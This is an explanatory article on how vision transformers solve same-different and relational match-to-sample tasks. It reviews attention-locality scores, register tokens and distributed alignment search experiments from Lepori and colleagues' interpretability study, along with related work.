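# How vision transformers judge same and different: a perceptual stage followed by a relational stage

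## The two same-different tasks and the models tested on them

A same-different judgment is a decision about whether two things match. Bees, ducklings, crows and primates can all learn to make it. People rely on it even to count the plates on a table, because they have to recognize each plate as another instance of the same object. Artificial vision networks have had more trouble. Kim, Ricci and Serre reported in 2018 that convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of that decade, struggled to learn the relation. Later convolutional networks often learned it only for familiar kinds of shape. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, then found that a newer kind of network, the vision transformer, could apply the relation to unfamiliar images. Their best model, trained on pairs of squiggly outlines,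 scored above 95% (the median of five runs) on handwritten characters, colored shapes and photographs of objects. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, got a small convolutional network to about 95% on most unseen kinds of shape by changing only the training algorithm.

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied how successful transformers arrive at their answers. They used mechanistic interpretability, which examines a trained network's internal activity to try to work out the procedure it follows. They argued that some vision transformers work in two stages, first building a representation of each object and then comparing the representations.

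### From image to answer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a vision transformer that cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. In the variant ViT-B/16, "B" stands for the base size and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels, so a 224-by-224-pixel image yields a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. The network flattens each patch into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. The result is a token, a vector of 768 numbers that represents the patch. An extra token, the classification token, does not correspond to any patch.

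The tokens then pass through twelve layers, numbered here from 0 to 11. Each layer changes every token in two steps (leaving out a rescaling before each):

$$z' = z + \text{attention}(z), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \text{MLP}(z')$$

Here $z$ is the set of token vectors, and the MLP is a small network that processes each token on its own. Both steps add to the vector, so at any layer a token's vector is the sum of its starting value and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that one layer writes to and later layers can read. What a layer writes stays there until another layer removes it, so a researcher can look for a piece of information at a particular token and layer, and can also change it there and run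 the remaining layers.

Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. Each layer has twelve attention heads working in parallel, 144 in the whole network. For every pair of tokens $i$ and $j$, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ from the two vectors, and for each $i$ the weights add up to 1. The head then adds to token $i$ the quantity

$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$, and the learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine which part of that vector the head picks up and in what form it delivers it. When token $i$ "attends" to token $j$, then, information flows from $j$ to $i$. The MLP never mixes tokens, which leaves attention as the only route by which anything about one object can reach the tokens of another, and any comparison between two objects in separate patches has to go through it.

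An attention head in layer 0 can connect any two patches, however far apart. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so it combines information from distant regions only in its deeper layers. The transformer's design therefore doesn't require it to process each object separately before comparing them, and if it does, it learned to do so in training. At the end, a linear classifier maps the classification token to "same" or "different".

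### Discrimination and relational match-to-sample

The simpler of the two tasks, discrimination, requires one comparison between the two objects in an image. The correct answer is "same" if they match in both shape and color, and "different" if they differ in either. For example, if a white square contains an orange cross toward the left and a brown cross lower down on the right, the answer is "different" because the colors don't match. If both crosses were orange, the answer would be "same".

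Relational match-to-sample, or RMTS, puts two pairs of objects in an image. The display pair always sits in the top left corner, and the sample pair can be anywhere else. Each pair is either "same" or "different", and the correct answer is "same" when both pairs are "same" or both are "different". For example, an image might have an orange cross beside a dark blue star in the top left corner, and a green bow tie beside a red one further down. No two objects match, but the correct answer is "same" because both pairs are "different". If the green bow tie were red, the sample pair would match and the correct answer would be "different".

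RMTS is thus a judgment about two earlier judgments. Knowing the relation in one pair doesn't help, because in a balanced set of images a matching display pair goes with a matching sample pair half the time. Lepori and colleagues chose RMTS because children under six and nonhuman animals struggle with it, whereas many species manage discrimination. A network could in principle map arrangements of four objects directly to answers without an intermediate step that represents "same", so whether a trained model has such a step has to be tested. The task therefore doesn't quite guarantee their claim that a model must form explicit representations of "sameness" and "difference" and then operate on them.

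### Objects made to fit the grid

All the objects are combinations of 16 shapes and 16 colors, for 256 possible objects. Each color varies from pixel to pixel. For a red object, the program that generates the images draws each pixel's red, green and blue values at random around 233, 30 and 90 on a scale of 0 to 255, and it draws new values for every image. Two red crosses in the same image therefore differ pixel by pixel, and a model cannot solve the task by checking whether individual pixels match. Each object's position also varies at random by a few pixels within its allotted space.

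Each task has 6,400 training images, half "same" and half "different", with validation and test sets of equal size. Lepori and colleagues also made a restricted version of the training data, with 32 objects and only two colors per shape, to test models on shape-color combinations missing from training.

The most important design choice is to align the objects with the patches. In a model with 32-pixel patches, each object lies inside one patch. In models with 16-pixel patches, or 14-pixel patches in one case, each object occupies a two-by-two block of patches. A discrimination image in ViT-B/16 therefore has eight object tokens out of 196, and the experimenters know which four belong to each object.

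Copying the color of one object into another inside the network requires knowing which tokens carry each object. The techniques for this kind of editing come from research on language models, where the input already arrives as discrete units such as words. If the objects had been placed arbitrarily, a single token might have held the edge of a cross and some background, and the same cross might have been divided differently among the tokens in the next image. The tokens to copy from would then not have matched up cleanly with the tokens to copy into.

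This design makes the images much less realistic. In natural scenes, objects do not line up with a grid of patches, and they vary in size, overlap and appear against clutter. The objects here are all about the same size and lie on plain white, so finding where one ends is nearly trivial. The design may also make the comparison itself easier. If two identical crosses each fill a two-by-two block, the upper left patch of one looks much like the upper left patch of the other, so comparing matching patches could solve much of the task. Tartaglini and colleagues had placed their objects at random positions, without this alignment. Lepori and colleagues do have a photorealistic test set that relaxes these conditions, but they ran their editing experiments on the aligned shapes.

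### Six starting points

Lepori and colleagues built most of their models by taking networks that other groups had already trained on large image collections and training them further on one of the two tasks, a step known as fine-tuning. The six starting points differ in the objective of the earlier training and in how many images it used.

| Starting point | What the pretraining rewarded | Images |
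|---|---|---|
| CLIP | matching photographs with their captions | 400 million |
| DINOv2 | consistent outputs for different views of one image, plus prediction of hidden patches; no labels | 142 million |
| ImageNet | naming the category of a labeled photograph | 14.2 million |
| DINO | consistent outputs for different views of one image; no labels | 1.28 million |
| MAE | reconstructing the hidden patches of an image | 1.28 million |
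| Random weights | no pretraining | none |

The experiments focus mostly on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) because Tartaglini and colleagues had already found it the best at generalizing. During training, CLIP receives a batch of N images with their N captions and learns to pick the true pairs from the N × N possible ones (*Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*, 2023). The main experiments use CLIP ViT-B/16, and a second version with 32-pixel patches serves as a check. DINOv2 has 14-pixel patches, and the remaining models have 16-pixel ones.

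CLIP and DINOv2 were pretrained on far more data than the other models and with different methods, so an advantage they share could come from either. DINO and MAE come closest to a controlled comparison because they had equal amounts of pretraining data but different training objectives. Tartaglini and colleagues had suggested several reasons for CLIP's strong performance, including the number and variety of its training images and the presence of phrases such as "same" or "two of" in its captions. DINOv2 was trained without captions, but after fine-tuning, both it and CLIP reached at least 97% accuracy on held-out images in both tasks, so captions are not necessary for that level of accuracy.

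Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each task, using the same procedure for every model. Each copy was trained on the 6,400 images 200 times with the AdamW optimizer and a learning rate of 0.000001, which keeps each adjustment to the weights very small. The researchers tried two schedules for lowering the learning rate during training and selected models by their accuracy on the validation images.

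The network with random weights is a baseline for measuring what pretraining contributes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had observed that transformers generalize poorly when trained on too little data, because they must learn even the spatial relations between patches from examples, and 6,400 images is very little. The published settings also give one learning rate for all models, and a rate suited to fine-tuning a pretrained network may be too low for one that starts from random weights. The random-weight model's failures could therefore come partly from the learning rate, not only from the lack of pretraining.

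### Several algorithms, one score

Models can reach high accuracy on these tasks by quite different procedures. In one of Tartaglini and colleagues' datasets, objects that differ always differ in color, texture and shape, so a model that looked only at color would score 100%, and so would one that looked only at shape. To see which rule their models followed, they built images of pairs that match in some properties but not others. A transformer trained from random weights had 91% accuracy on the ordinary images, but it also answered "same" for 86% of pairs that matched only in color. A CLIP model that scored 100% on the ordinary images answered "same" for 89% of pairs that shared color and texture but not shape. The figure fell to 2% after fine-tuning on plain gray shapes.

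The discrimination task of Lepori and colleagues closes part of this gap, because its "different" pairs may differ in only one property. Such pairs are rare, however, if pairs are drawn uniformly at random, as the description suggests. Of the 32,640 possible pairs of unlike objects, 1,920 (one in seventeen) share a color. A model that ignored shape would be wrong on about 6% of the "different" images and none of the "same" ones, so its accuracy would be about 97%. The fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 models scored higher, at over 99%, but comparing both properties instead of color alone raises accuracy by only about three points.

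Memorization is another possibility. The ordinary test images show the same 256 objects as the training images, in new positions and with new noise. A network could have learned 256 separate detectors, one for each object appearing twice, and gotten every test image right without any general notion of a match. Puebla and Bowers had made a broader complaint in *Can Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Same-Different Relations?*, calling most earlier results on convolutional networks inconclusive because the test images came from the same pixel-level distribution as the training images.

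Testing on new shapes and colors rules out the detectors, at least for a network trained from scratch. For a pretrained network, it is harder to know which shapes and colors are new. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the public internet, but *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the dataset was never publicly released, so outsiders can't check which shapes the model was trained on. Lepori and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for examining the network's internal activity.

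Even if a model succeeds on shapes that really are new, more than one procedure could explain its success. One network might combine each object's four tokens into a code for shape and color, then compare the two codes. Another might match the upper left patch of one object with the upper left patch of the other, and so on for the remaining patches, without representing either object as a whole. On aligned stimuli like these, the two networks could give the same answer to every test image and differ only in their intermediate vectors.

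## What marks a stage: attention within objects, then between them

If a transformer processes each object before comparing the two, its early attention heads should move information among the tokens of a single object, and its later heads should move information from one object to the other. Lepori and colleagues tested for this order by scoring every attention head on where the object tokens attend.

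### Scoring a head

For one head and one image, the calculation starts with the share of an object's attention that leaves the object:

$$g(o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i \in o}\;\sum_{j \notin o} A_{ij}$$

Here $o$ is the set of tokens that make up the object (four in ViT-B/16), $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $j$ runs over image patches only, not the classification token. An image with two objects yields two shares, and the head's score for that image is the larger one. The head's final score is the average over 1,000 images, 500 "same" and 500 "different". Heads with scores near 0 are local and heads with scores near 1 are global.

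Suppose an image contains an orange cross and a brown cross. In some head, the tokens of the orange cross put 70% of their attention on the orange cross, 20% on the brown one and 10% on blank background, so the share that falls outside their own object is 0.30. The tokens of the brown cross put 55% on the brown cross, 5% on the orange one and 40% on the background, so their share is 0.45. The head's score for this image is the larger share, 0.45, so a head counts as local only if the tokens of both objects attend mostly to their own object.

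Most of that 0.45 comes from attention to blank white patches, and only 0.05 from attention to the other cross. A head can therefore score high without comparing the objects, or even without having learned anything. A head that spread its attention evenly over all 196 patches would score 0.98, because 192 of them lie outside any given object. Local heads are the informative ones, because a network has to learn to confine its attention to four patches.

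To tell these cases apart, Lepori and colleagues also plotted separate curves for attention within an object, to the other object in the pair (within-pair), to the other pair in RMTS (between-pair) and to the background. Each curve shows the highest share of attention that any of the twelve heads reached at each layer. Different curves can reflect different heads, so several can be high at the same layer even though one head's shares can't add up to more than 1.

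### The order of the peaks

In CLIP ViT-B/16, local heads dominate the first half of the network and global heads dominate the deeper layers. The table gives the layers where the curves peak.

| Model | Discrimination | RMTS |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/16 | within-object 3, within-pair 6, background 10 | within-object 3, within-pair 5, then between-pair, then background |
| CLIP B/32 | within-object 3, within-pair 6 | within-object 3, within-pair 5 |
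| DINOv2 | within-object 3, then within-pair, then background | within-object 3, within-pair 8, between-pair 11 |
| ImageNet | a loose version of the order | a loose version of the order |
| DINO, MAE | local and global heads mixed throughout | local and global heads mixed throughout |
| Random weights | almost no local heads | never learned the task |

The RMTS column for CLIP B/16 shows the order expected of a step-by-step solution, which would process each object, then compare the objects within each pair, then compare the pairs.

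DINOv2 follows the same sequence less cleanly. Its peaks in the table exclude layer 0, where every kind of attention spikes at once. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the spike is an artifact of image size. DINOv2 learned its position vectors on images of 518 by 518 pixels, a grid of 37 by 37 patches, and the vectors had to be interpolated to fit the 16-by-16 grid of the test images. In RMTS, DINOv2's attention to the background also stays fairly high at all depths.

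Lepori and colleagues plotted the attention of four randomly chosen heads of CLIP B/16 for one discrimination image. A head in layer 1 connects the left and right patches within each object. A head in layer 5 connects all four tokens of an object to one another, and a head in layer 6 connects the tokens of one object to those of the other. A head in layer 10 directs attention to object and background tokens, which the researchers interpret as storage, possibly of the answer. The plots cover only four of 144 heads and one image, so they illustrate the scores but add little evidence. Heads from the network with random starting weights showed no easily interpretable pattern.

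The order also appears outside the clean grid. Lepori and colleagues ran the fine-tuned models on their photorealistic images of 3D objects on a textured table, where objects are sometimes partly hidden and vary in distance from the camera. CLIP's curves again peaked at layers 3, 6 and 10. The early layers attended more to the background, probably because it contains detail, so fewer heads counted as local. DINOv2 again followed the order more loosely, although its answers on these images were no better than chance.

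### Does more pretraining data produce the order?

The order of attention, within objects and then between them, is clearest in CLIP and DINOv2, which were pretrained on the most images. It is less clear in the ImageNet model, which was pretrained on fewer, and absent in DINO and MAE, which were pretrained on the fewest. Lepori and colleagues conjecture that the scale of pretraining, rather than its objective, leads a model to form local object representations first and relate them afterwards.

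The ranking fits, but it rests on five models, and no two of them differ only in the amount of data. DINO and DINOv2 come closest, since they share most of their objective and DINOv2 had about 110 times as many images. But Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* that DINOv2's added loss for predicting hidden patches encourages tokens to retain local information. That loss could itself promote local attention. It is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because MAE also learns by filling in hidden patches and does not attend within objects first and then between them.

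The conjecture draws on an earlier experiment that held the objective fixed. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, trained image classifiers on either ImageNet alone (about 1.3 million images) or a collection of 300 million images. Two large networks, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, developed local heads in their early layers only with the larger collection, but the smaller ViT-B/32 developed them on ImageNet alone. The models in the same-different study are all base size, like ViT-B/32, so the result for the larger networks is weaker evidence about them. ViT-B/32 isn't an exact match either, because it divides an image into 49 patches and most of the models in the study use 196.

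Vision transformers can also learn local attention without a large dataset. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on 50,000 to 100,000 images. They measured the average distance over which each head attends, on a scale where 0 means that every patch attends only to itself. In networks trained on CIFAR-100, the most local head had a distance of 0.316 with light data augmentation (random crops and flips) and 0.008 with a modern training recipe. They then added and removed parts of the recipe one by one and traced the effect to CutMix, which pastes a rectangle of one training image into another, so that the network has to classify from partial views. The most local head's distance was at most 0.024 in every version with CutMix and above 0.21 in every version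 without it.

On the 8-by-8 grid, neighboring patches are 0.10 apart, so a distance of 0.008 means that more than 90% of each patch's attention in that head stays on the patch itself. The head is local, but it passes almost no information between the parts of an object. The experiment shows that the training recipe can change how local a network's attention is when the amount of data is fixed. It doesn't show that CutMix would produce the full sequence of attention within objects, then between them.

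The training objective also seems to matter in the layers where the comparison would take place. In *Teaching Matters* (2022), attention maps averaged over 5,000 images differ clearly between types of supervision in the middle and late layers. Data scale may well contribute to the two-stage order, but these comparisons are not enough to conclude that it is responsible "rather than training objective." A direct test would be to train one architecture with one objective on, say, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million images, fine-tune each version on the same-different tasks, and compute the head scores.

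The local heads probably predate the same-different task. Raghu and colleagues fine-tuned networks on several datasets, including medical and satellite images, and found that the first four or five layers changed little in every case. The small learning rate that Lepori and colleagues used would also have limited changes. If so, the early layers already attended locally, and fine-tuning taught the later layers to use their output.

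### Blank patches as storage

After layer 6 in CLIP, nearly all the attention that object tokens send outside their own object goes to the background. This looks odd because the background is plain white. Lepori and colleagues suggest that processing may have moved into register tokens, which a network uses as scratch space rather than to describe part of the image.

Darcet and colleagues noticed that some patch tokens in large vision transformers develop unusually large norms (vector lengths). As Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) recount in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, these tokens appear mostly in uniform areas such as plain background, lose the information about their own patch and hold information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues proposed adding a few blank tokens, called registers, to hold this whole-image information instead.

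Jiang and colleagues found that fewer than ten neurons drive the outlier tokens in a ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP trained on other data. The outliers appear after the MLP of layer 6. Zeroing the neurons cut the network's ImageNet classification accuracy by about 20%, but moving their activity to an extra blank token left accuracy unchanged. In a larger DINOv2 model, a linear classifier trained on a single outlier token identified the image category with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for one trained on the classification token and 73.3% for one trained on a token from the center of the image. So outlier tokens can hold a summary of the image, and in OpenCLIP they emerge at about the depth where attention to the background becomes dominant in the same-different models.

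The match in timing is suggestive, but the attention curves are weak evidence that background tokens store information about the objects. In a discrimination image, 188 of the 196 patches are blank, so a head that spread its attention evenly would put 96% of it on the background. Because attention moves information from the attended token to the attending one, storage would also require background tokens to attend to object tokens, which neither the head score nor the curves measure. At most, the curves could show object tokens retrieving information already stored in the background.

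A head may also attend to a background token because it is doing no useful computation. Its attention weights must still add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere. Jiang and colleagues note that language models have similar "attention sinks", tokens that draw heavy attention, and that the outliers in a vision transformer can be replaced by a fixed bias in the attention step. Because that bias is constant, it carries no information about whether two crosses match.

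The evidence for registers is even weaker in DINOv2. Lepori and colleagues suggest that it uses register tokens more than the other models do when solving RMTS. But Baxevanakis and colleagues, who repeated the work of Darcet and colleagues on more models, found no high-norm tokens in DINOv2-B, the size used in the same-different study, though they did find them in the base-size OpenCLIP model. They also distinguished high attention from high norm, which earlier work had conflated. In the larger DINOv2-L, some tokens receive a lot of attention from the classification token without having a large norm. Background tokens in the same-different models could be of this kind, and such tokens may not store the same information as high-norm tokens.

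The newest evidence also casts some doubt on how much information outlier tokens hold. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) studied layer 8 of DINOv2-small with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. It found that outlier tokens mostly carry background and texture. Removing the five most active features from these tokens changed the similarity of the network's representations by 0.31%, compared with 48.17% for the dedicated registers in a version trained with them. The 48.17% figure is little evidence about particular features, because removing the five least active ones had almost the same effect (47.05%). The 0.31% figure is limited by how the paper defined outliers, as the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest norms. This rule selects tokens even in a network that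 has no outliers.

Measuring the norm of the blank tokens after layer 6 in the fine-tuned models would help settle the matter. So would testing whether the answer changes when those tokens are overwritten with the tokens from an image that has the opposite answer.

### One boundary or a gradual shift?

Some movement from local to global attention is normal in vision transformers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that attention reaches farther with depth, although a few heads already cover most of the image in the lowest layers. Raghu and colleagues measured attention distance in pixels and found a mixture of short-range and long-range heads in the lowest layers and only long-range heads in the highest. Their networks classified photographs and did not have to compare pairs of objects. Any account of the same-different models therefore has to allow for this general tendency.

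Unlike distance, the head score depends on where the objects are, so a head that attends to an adjacent blank patch or a neighboring object is local by distance but global by the head score. With these stimuli, no head can be global by distance and local by the head score, because an object covers only two patches by two and attention within it is always short-range. The early local heads could therefore be the ordinary short-range heads of any vision transformer. The within-pair peak goes beyond the general shift from local to global attention. In discrimination, the two objects sit at random places, so to score high on the within-pair curve a head has to pick out the other object's four patches among the 192 outside the object it attends from.

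The RMTS sequence is harder to interpret because the display pair is in the top left corner, and its two objects will usually be closer to each other than to the sample pair. A network whose attention reached farther at each layer would also connect the objects in that pair before it connected the two pairs. Sorting the test images by the distance between objects would separate this effect of distance from a sequence of distinct processing stages.

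The curves in Lepori and colleagues' paper show a less clean transition than the abrupt change they describe at the within-pair peak. Within-pair attention climbs steadily through the early layers before it peaks, attention to the background starts to rise around layer 4, and within-object attention stays high for longer in CLIP B/32 than in B/16. The order of the peaks is stable, but placing the boundary between layers 5 and 6 is partly a convenience.

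In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared each token's vector at every layer with its vector at every other layer. In many different models, the layers fell into a few contiguous blocks with similar vectors inside each block. The algorithm that placed the boundaries returns as many blocks as it is asked for, so their functional tests are stronger evidence. In DINOv2-B, swapping layers within a block preserved accuracy, but replacing a layer with one from a different block made the model collapse. They also trained a substitute network that repeatedly reuses two distinct layers, and it recovered 96% of DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet. Layers within a block therefore seem to perform roughly interchangeable operations.

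That supports the idea of stages in general, but not this particular pair. Jacobs and colleagues studied image classification, and their results don't tie a block boundary to the switch from within-object to between-object attention. The blocks also became more pronounced in small networks trained with stochastic depth, a technique that skips random layers during training and so presumably pushes neighboring layers to stand in for one another. The swap test could be repeated on the fine-tuned CLIP model. If its perceptual and relational stages are blocks of this kind, exchanging layers 2 and 3 should do little harm, while exchanging layers 3 and 6 should ruin the answers.

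Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, found a more gradual change across layers. They tested whether images that are nearest neighbors at one layer are still neighbors at another. They saw no sharp break in the transformers, where the neighborhoods changed gradually from layer to layer, with a stretch of very similar layers in the middle. The changes were much more erratic in a convolutional network.

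Attention can switch from within objects to between them in a single layer without changing the object tokens much, because each layer only adds to what a token already holds, and the addition can be small. Raghu and colleagues found that in the second half of a ViT-B/16, the layers add little to the patch tokens but change the classification token a lot. The reverse was true in the first half.

In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) trained linear probes to read the edges of objects and the distance to a surface from each patch token of a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet. The probes' performance rose steeply in the early blocks, with most of the gain for edges in the first three, and then levelled off. Sanghavi reports a finer sequence, in which edges were easiest to read after five blocks and distance after eight, but his results give little support for that order. The error for distance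 was the same after five blocks as after eight (0.0875), and a small nonlinear probe did best after six blocks for distance and after six or seven for edges.

The order of attention, within objects and then between them, is also incomplete evidence of what the model computes. A head's output depends on its value matrix $W_V$ as well as its attention weights, so a large weight on a token contributes almost nothing if the token's relevant content is near zero. The score also excludes the classification token, which produces the final answer. The order is neither necessary nor sufficient for correct answers. MAE lacks it but reached 98.0% on the ordinary discrimination test and beat the ImageNet model on RMTS, 93.4% to 89.3%. DINOv2 kept the order on photorealistic images that it could not judge correctly.

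In CLIP B/32, each object fits inside a single patch, so "within-object attention" means that a token attends to itself. The attention peaks fall at the same layers as in B/16, but the early heads cannot be assembling an object from its parts, because there is only one part. The attention pattern therefore doesn't show what the early layers compute. Any processing they do on an object acts on one vector at a time, so identifying it requires examining and editing that vector.

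## Separate codes for shape and color

Lepori and colleagues edited those vectors to test their hypothesis that the early layers build a code for each object in which shape and color occupy separate parts. Researchers call such a code disentangled because one property can change while the other stays the same.

### Reading a color and changing it

Researchers commonly check whether a vector contains a property by training a linear probe, a linear classifier that reads the property from the vector. A probe can succeed even when the code is not disentangled. For example, a network could reserve one unit for each of the 256 objects, with the value 1 for that object and 0 for all others. A probe can read the color without error by adding up, for each color, the sixteen units for objects of that color. To turn a red cross into a blue cross, we could remove what the probe reads as red and insert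 what it reads as blue. The probe would then read blue, but the unit for the red cross would still be at 15/16 and the unit for the blue cross only at 1/16, so a later layer that responds to red crosses would still respond.

The edit fails because in this code, changing red to blue takes a different vector for each shape. In a disentangled code, the same vector turns a red cross blue and a red star blue. Raw pixels aren't disentangled either, because recoloring a cross and recoloring a star change partly different sets of pixels. A vision transformer that has separate codes for shape and color must therefore have computed them.

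A probe also does not show whether the rest of the network uses the property. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (*Interpretability at Scale*, 2023) raise this objection to every method that only observes a network, and recommend intervening on its internal values instead.

### The algorithm under test

An intervention needs a prediction, and the prediction comes from a hypothesized algorithm. For discrimination, Lepori and colleagues proposed these steps:

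1. Extract the shape and the color of each object.
2. Compare the two shapes, and compare the two colors.
3. Answer "same" only if both comparisons find a match.

The algorithm for RMTS is slightly longer, since it has to judge each pair and then compare the two judgments.

Another algorithm could give every object a single identity number from 1 to 256 and compare the numbers. It would give the same answer as the three-step algorithm on every possible image. The two can be told apart only by changing a color alone inside the network, because the second algorithm has no separate entry for color. For example, the correct answer for an image with an orange cross and a brown cross is "different". If the network follows the three steps, replacing "orange" with "brown" in its record of the orange cross should change the answer to "same".

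This test covers only the first step. A network could encode shape and color separately and still merge the other two steps, for instance by subtracting one object's whole vector from the other's and checking whether the result is zero. Such a network would pass every test in which an experimenter changes one object's color or shape, without ever comparing shape and color separately.

### Swapping part of an activation

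The basic operation is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines it for two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records some of its internal values, then runs it on the base, sets the same units to the recorded values, and lets the remaining layers continue from there. The expected answer is what the hypothesized algorithm would output on the base if the corresponding variable had taken its value from the source. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the network gives that answer.

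The difficulty is to know which units to copy. A network has no need to put color in one group of units and shape in another, and either property may take the form of a pattern across all 768 numbers of a token. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of Geiger and colleagues, looks for the pattern by rotating the vector first. With one source, the edited token is

$$h' = R^{\top}\big((1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} \;+\; m\odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

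Here $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$ are the token vectors from the two runs, $R$ is a rotation matrix, $R^{\top}$ reverses the rotation, and $m$ is a mask, a list of zeros and ones that multiplies the rotated vector entry by entry ($\odot$). The edited token takes the source's value where the mask is 1 and keeps the base's value elsewhere, including any activity that has no effect on the answer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a general form of DAS that gives such activity its own subspace (a set of directions).

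The following example uses invented vectors with two numbers per token instead of 768. Let

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad m = (1, 0)$$

After the rotation, the first number represents color (5 for orange, 10 for brown) and the second represents shape (10 for a cross, −5 for a star).

| Token | As the network stores it | After rotation (color, shape) |
|---|---|---|
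| Base: orange cross | (−5, 10) | (5, 10) |
| Source: brown star | (10, 5) | (10, −5) |
| Base with the source's color | (−2, 14) | (10, 10) |

The mask copies only the first rotated number, but this changes both stored numbers and makes the token that of a brown cross. If the researcher had copied the first stored number without rotating, the token would have become (10, 10). That rotates to (14, −2), and neither 14 nor −2 corresponds to any color or shape in the example.

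Geiger and colleagues measured how much the rotation helps on a task with the logic of RMTS. They trained a small network to classify whether two pairs of random vectors had the same relation, meaning that both pairs matched or both differed. They then tried to swap the network's internal representations of whether each pair matched. With learned rotations, the best swaps produced the predicted answer every time. The best result from an exhaustive search over groups of neighboring neurons was 60%, and the neuron-by-neuron swap closest to the learned one produced the predicted answer 73% of the time. Chance is about 50%.

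Training finds $R$ and $m$ while the network's weights stay fixed. For each pair of images, the procedure makes the swap, compares the network's answer with the predicted one, and adjusts $R$ and $m$ to reduce the error. In the original method, the researcher chose how many rotated dimensions to copy. Wu and colleagues made this number learnable, noting that a vector of 1,024 numbers would otherwise in principle need a separate run for every possible count. Lepori and colleagues learned a mask with one entry per dimension. Each entry starts between 0 and 1, moves toward one end or the other as a temperature parameter falls, and becomes exactly 0 or 1 at test time. A penalty on the number of selected dimensions discourages copying more than necessary.

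The search ran for 20 passes over the data, separately for each property at each layer. The procedure does not prevent the color directions from overlapping with the shape directions, so the evidence that the two are separate has to come from the choice of image pairs.

### Image pairs that only the right transfer can flip

In the discrimination task, Lepori and colleagues chose base images whose objects differ only in color, such as an orange cross and a brown cross. The source is another "different" image with one brown object. The swap replaces the orange cross's color with that brown, so the network should now answer "same". A swap that carried over the source's answer instead of its color would leave the answer as "different" and count as a failure. For the opposite direction, the base and source are both "same" images, but their colors differ, so moving the source's color into one of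 the base's objects should break the match. The researchers built the shape pairs in the same way.

A swap that turns "different" into "same" is more informative than one that turns "same" into "different". Almost any damage to one object could turn "same" into "different", because the damaged object no longer matches its partner. To turn "different" into "same", the swap has to give the orange cross exactly the right brown and leave its shape intact.

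Even that direction needs the source object to have a different shape. If the source's brown object were also a cross, the swap could copy the whole brown cross and succeed even if the code had no separable color. The description of the discrimination pairs gives the source object's color but not its shape, so how strictly the pairs test for disentanglement depends on how often the shapes differed. The penalty on copied dimensions, which Lepori and colleagues scaled to balance the error in the answer, discourages copying everything but does not rule it out.

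RMTS allows a different shortcut, which is to copy the source's answer. To make a source, the researchers took the base image and changed the color or shape of one object in the pair they did not intend to edit. The swap then moves the new property into an object of the other pair. Suppose the base has two orange crosses as its display pair and two green bow ties as its sample pair, so both pairs match and the answer is "same". In the source, one of the crosses is dark blue. Moving dark blue into one of the bow ties makes the sample pair mismatched, so the answer should become "different". But the source's answer is also "different", because its display pair no longer matches. A swap that copied this answer would therefore succeed without moving any color.

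The shortcut of copying the source's answer fails when the source object comes from a pair that was already "different". Suppose the display pair is an orange cross and a red star, again beside two green bow ties, so the base's answer is "different". Turning the cross dark blue leaves the display pair unmatched, so the source's answer is also "different". Moving dark blue into one bow tie makes both pairs "different", so the answer should become "same".

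The shortcut works whenever the source object belongs to a matching pair. It always works in the quarter of images where both pairs match, works half the time in the half where exactly one pair matches, and never works in the remaining quarter. Copying the answer would therefore succeed in 25% + 25% = 50% of cases, and Lepori and colleagues suggest this may be why their RMTS results stay near 50% in the deeper layers.

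The swap should change the network's answer in every pair, so a swap with no effect scores close to 0%, not 50%. A score near 50% can come from guessing, from copying the answer in RMTS, or from a swap that always pushes the network toward the same answer (if the two directions of change are equally common, as they are in RMTS).

### One code in four tokens

In CLIP B/32, a swap copies from one token into another. In B/16, an object has four tokens, and Lepori and colleagues trained one rotation and one mask for all four. They also randomly shuffled the source's four tokens before each training swap, so the upper right token of the base object might get its new shape from the lower left token of the source.

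The shuffling disrupts codes that describe only part of the object. If each token of a cross recorded only its own quarter of the outline, a shuffled swap would put the quarters in the wrong places, and the edited object would not match an intact cross. The training can succeed consistently only if every token holds much the same description of the whole object, so Lepori and colleagues count the success of DAS as evidence for whole-object codes.

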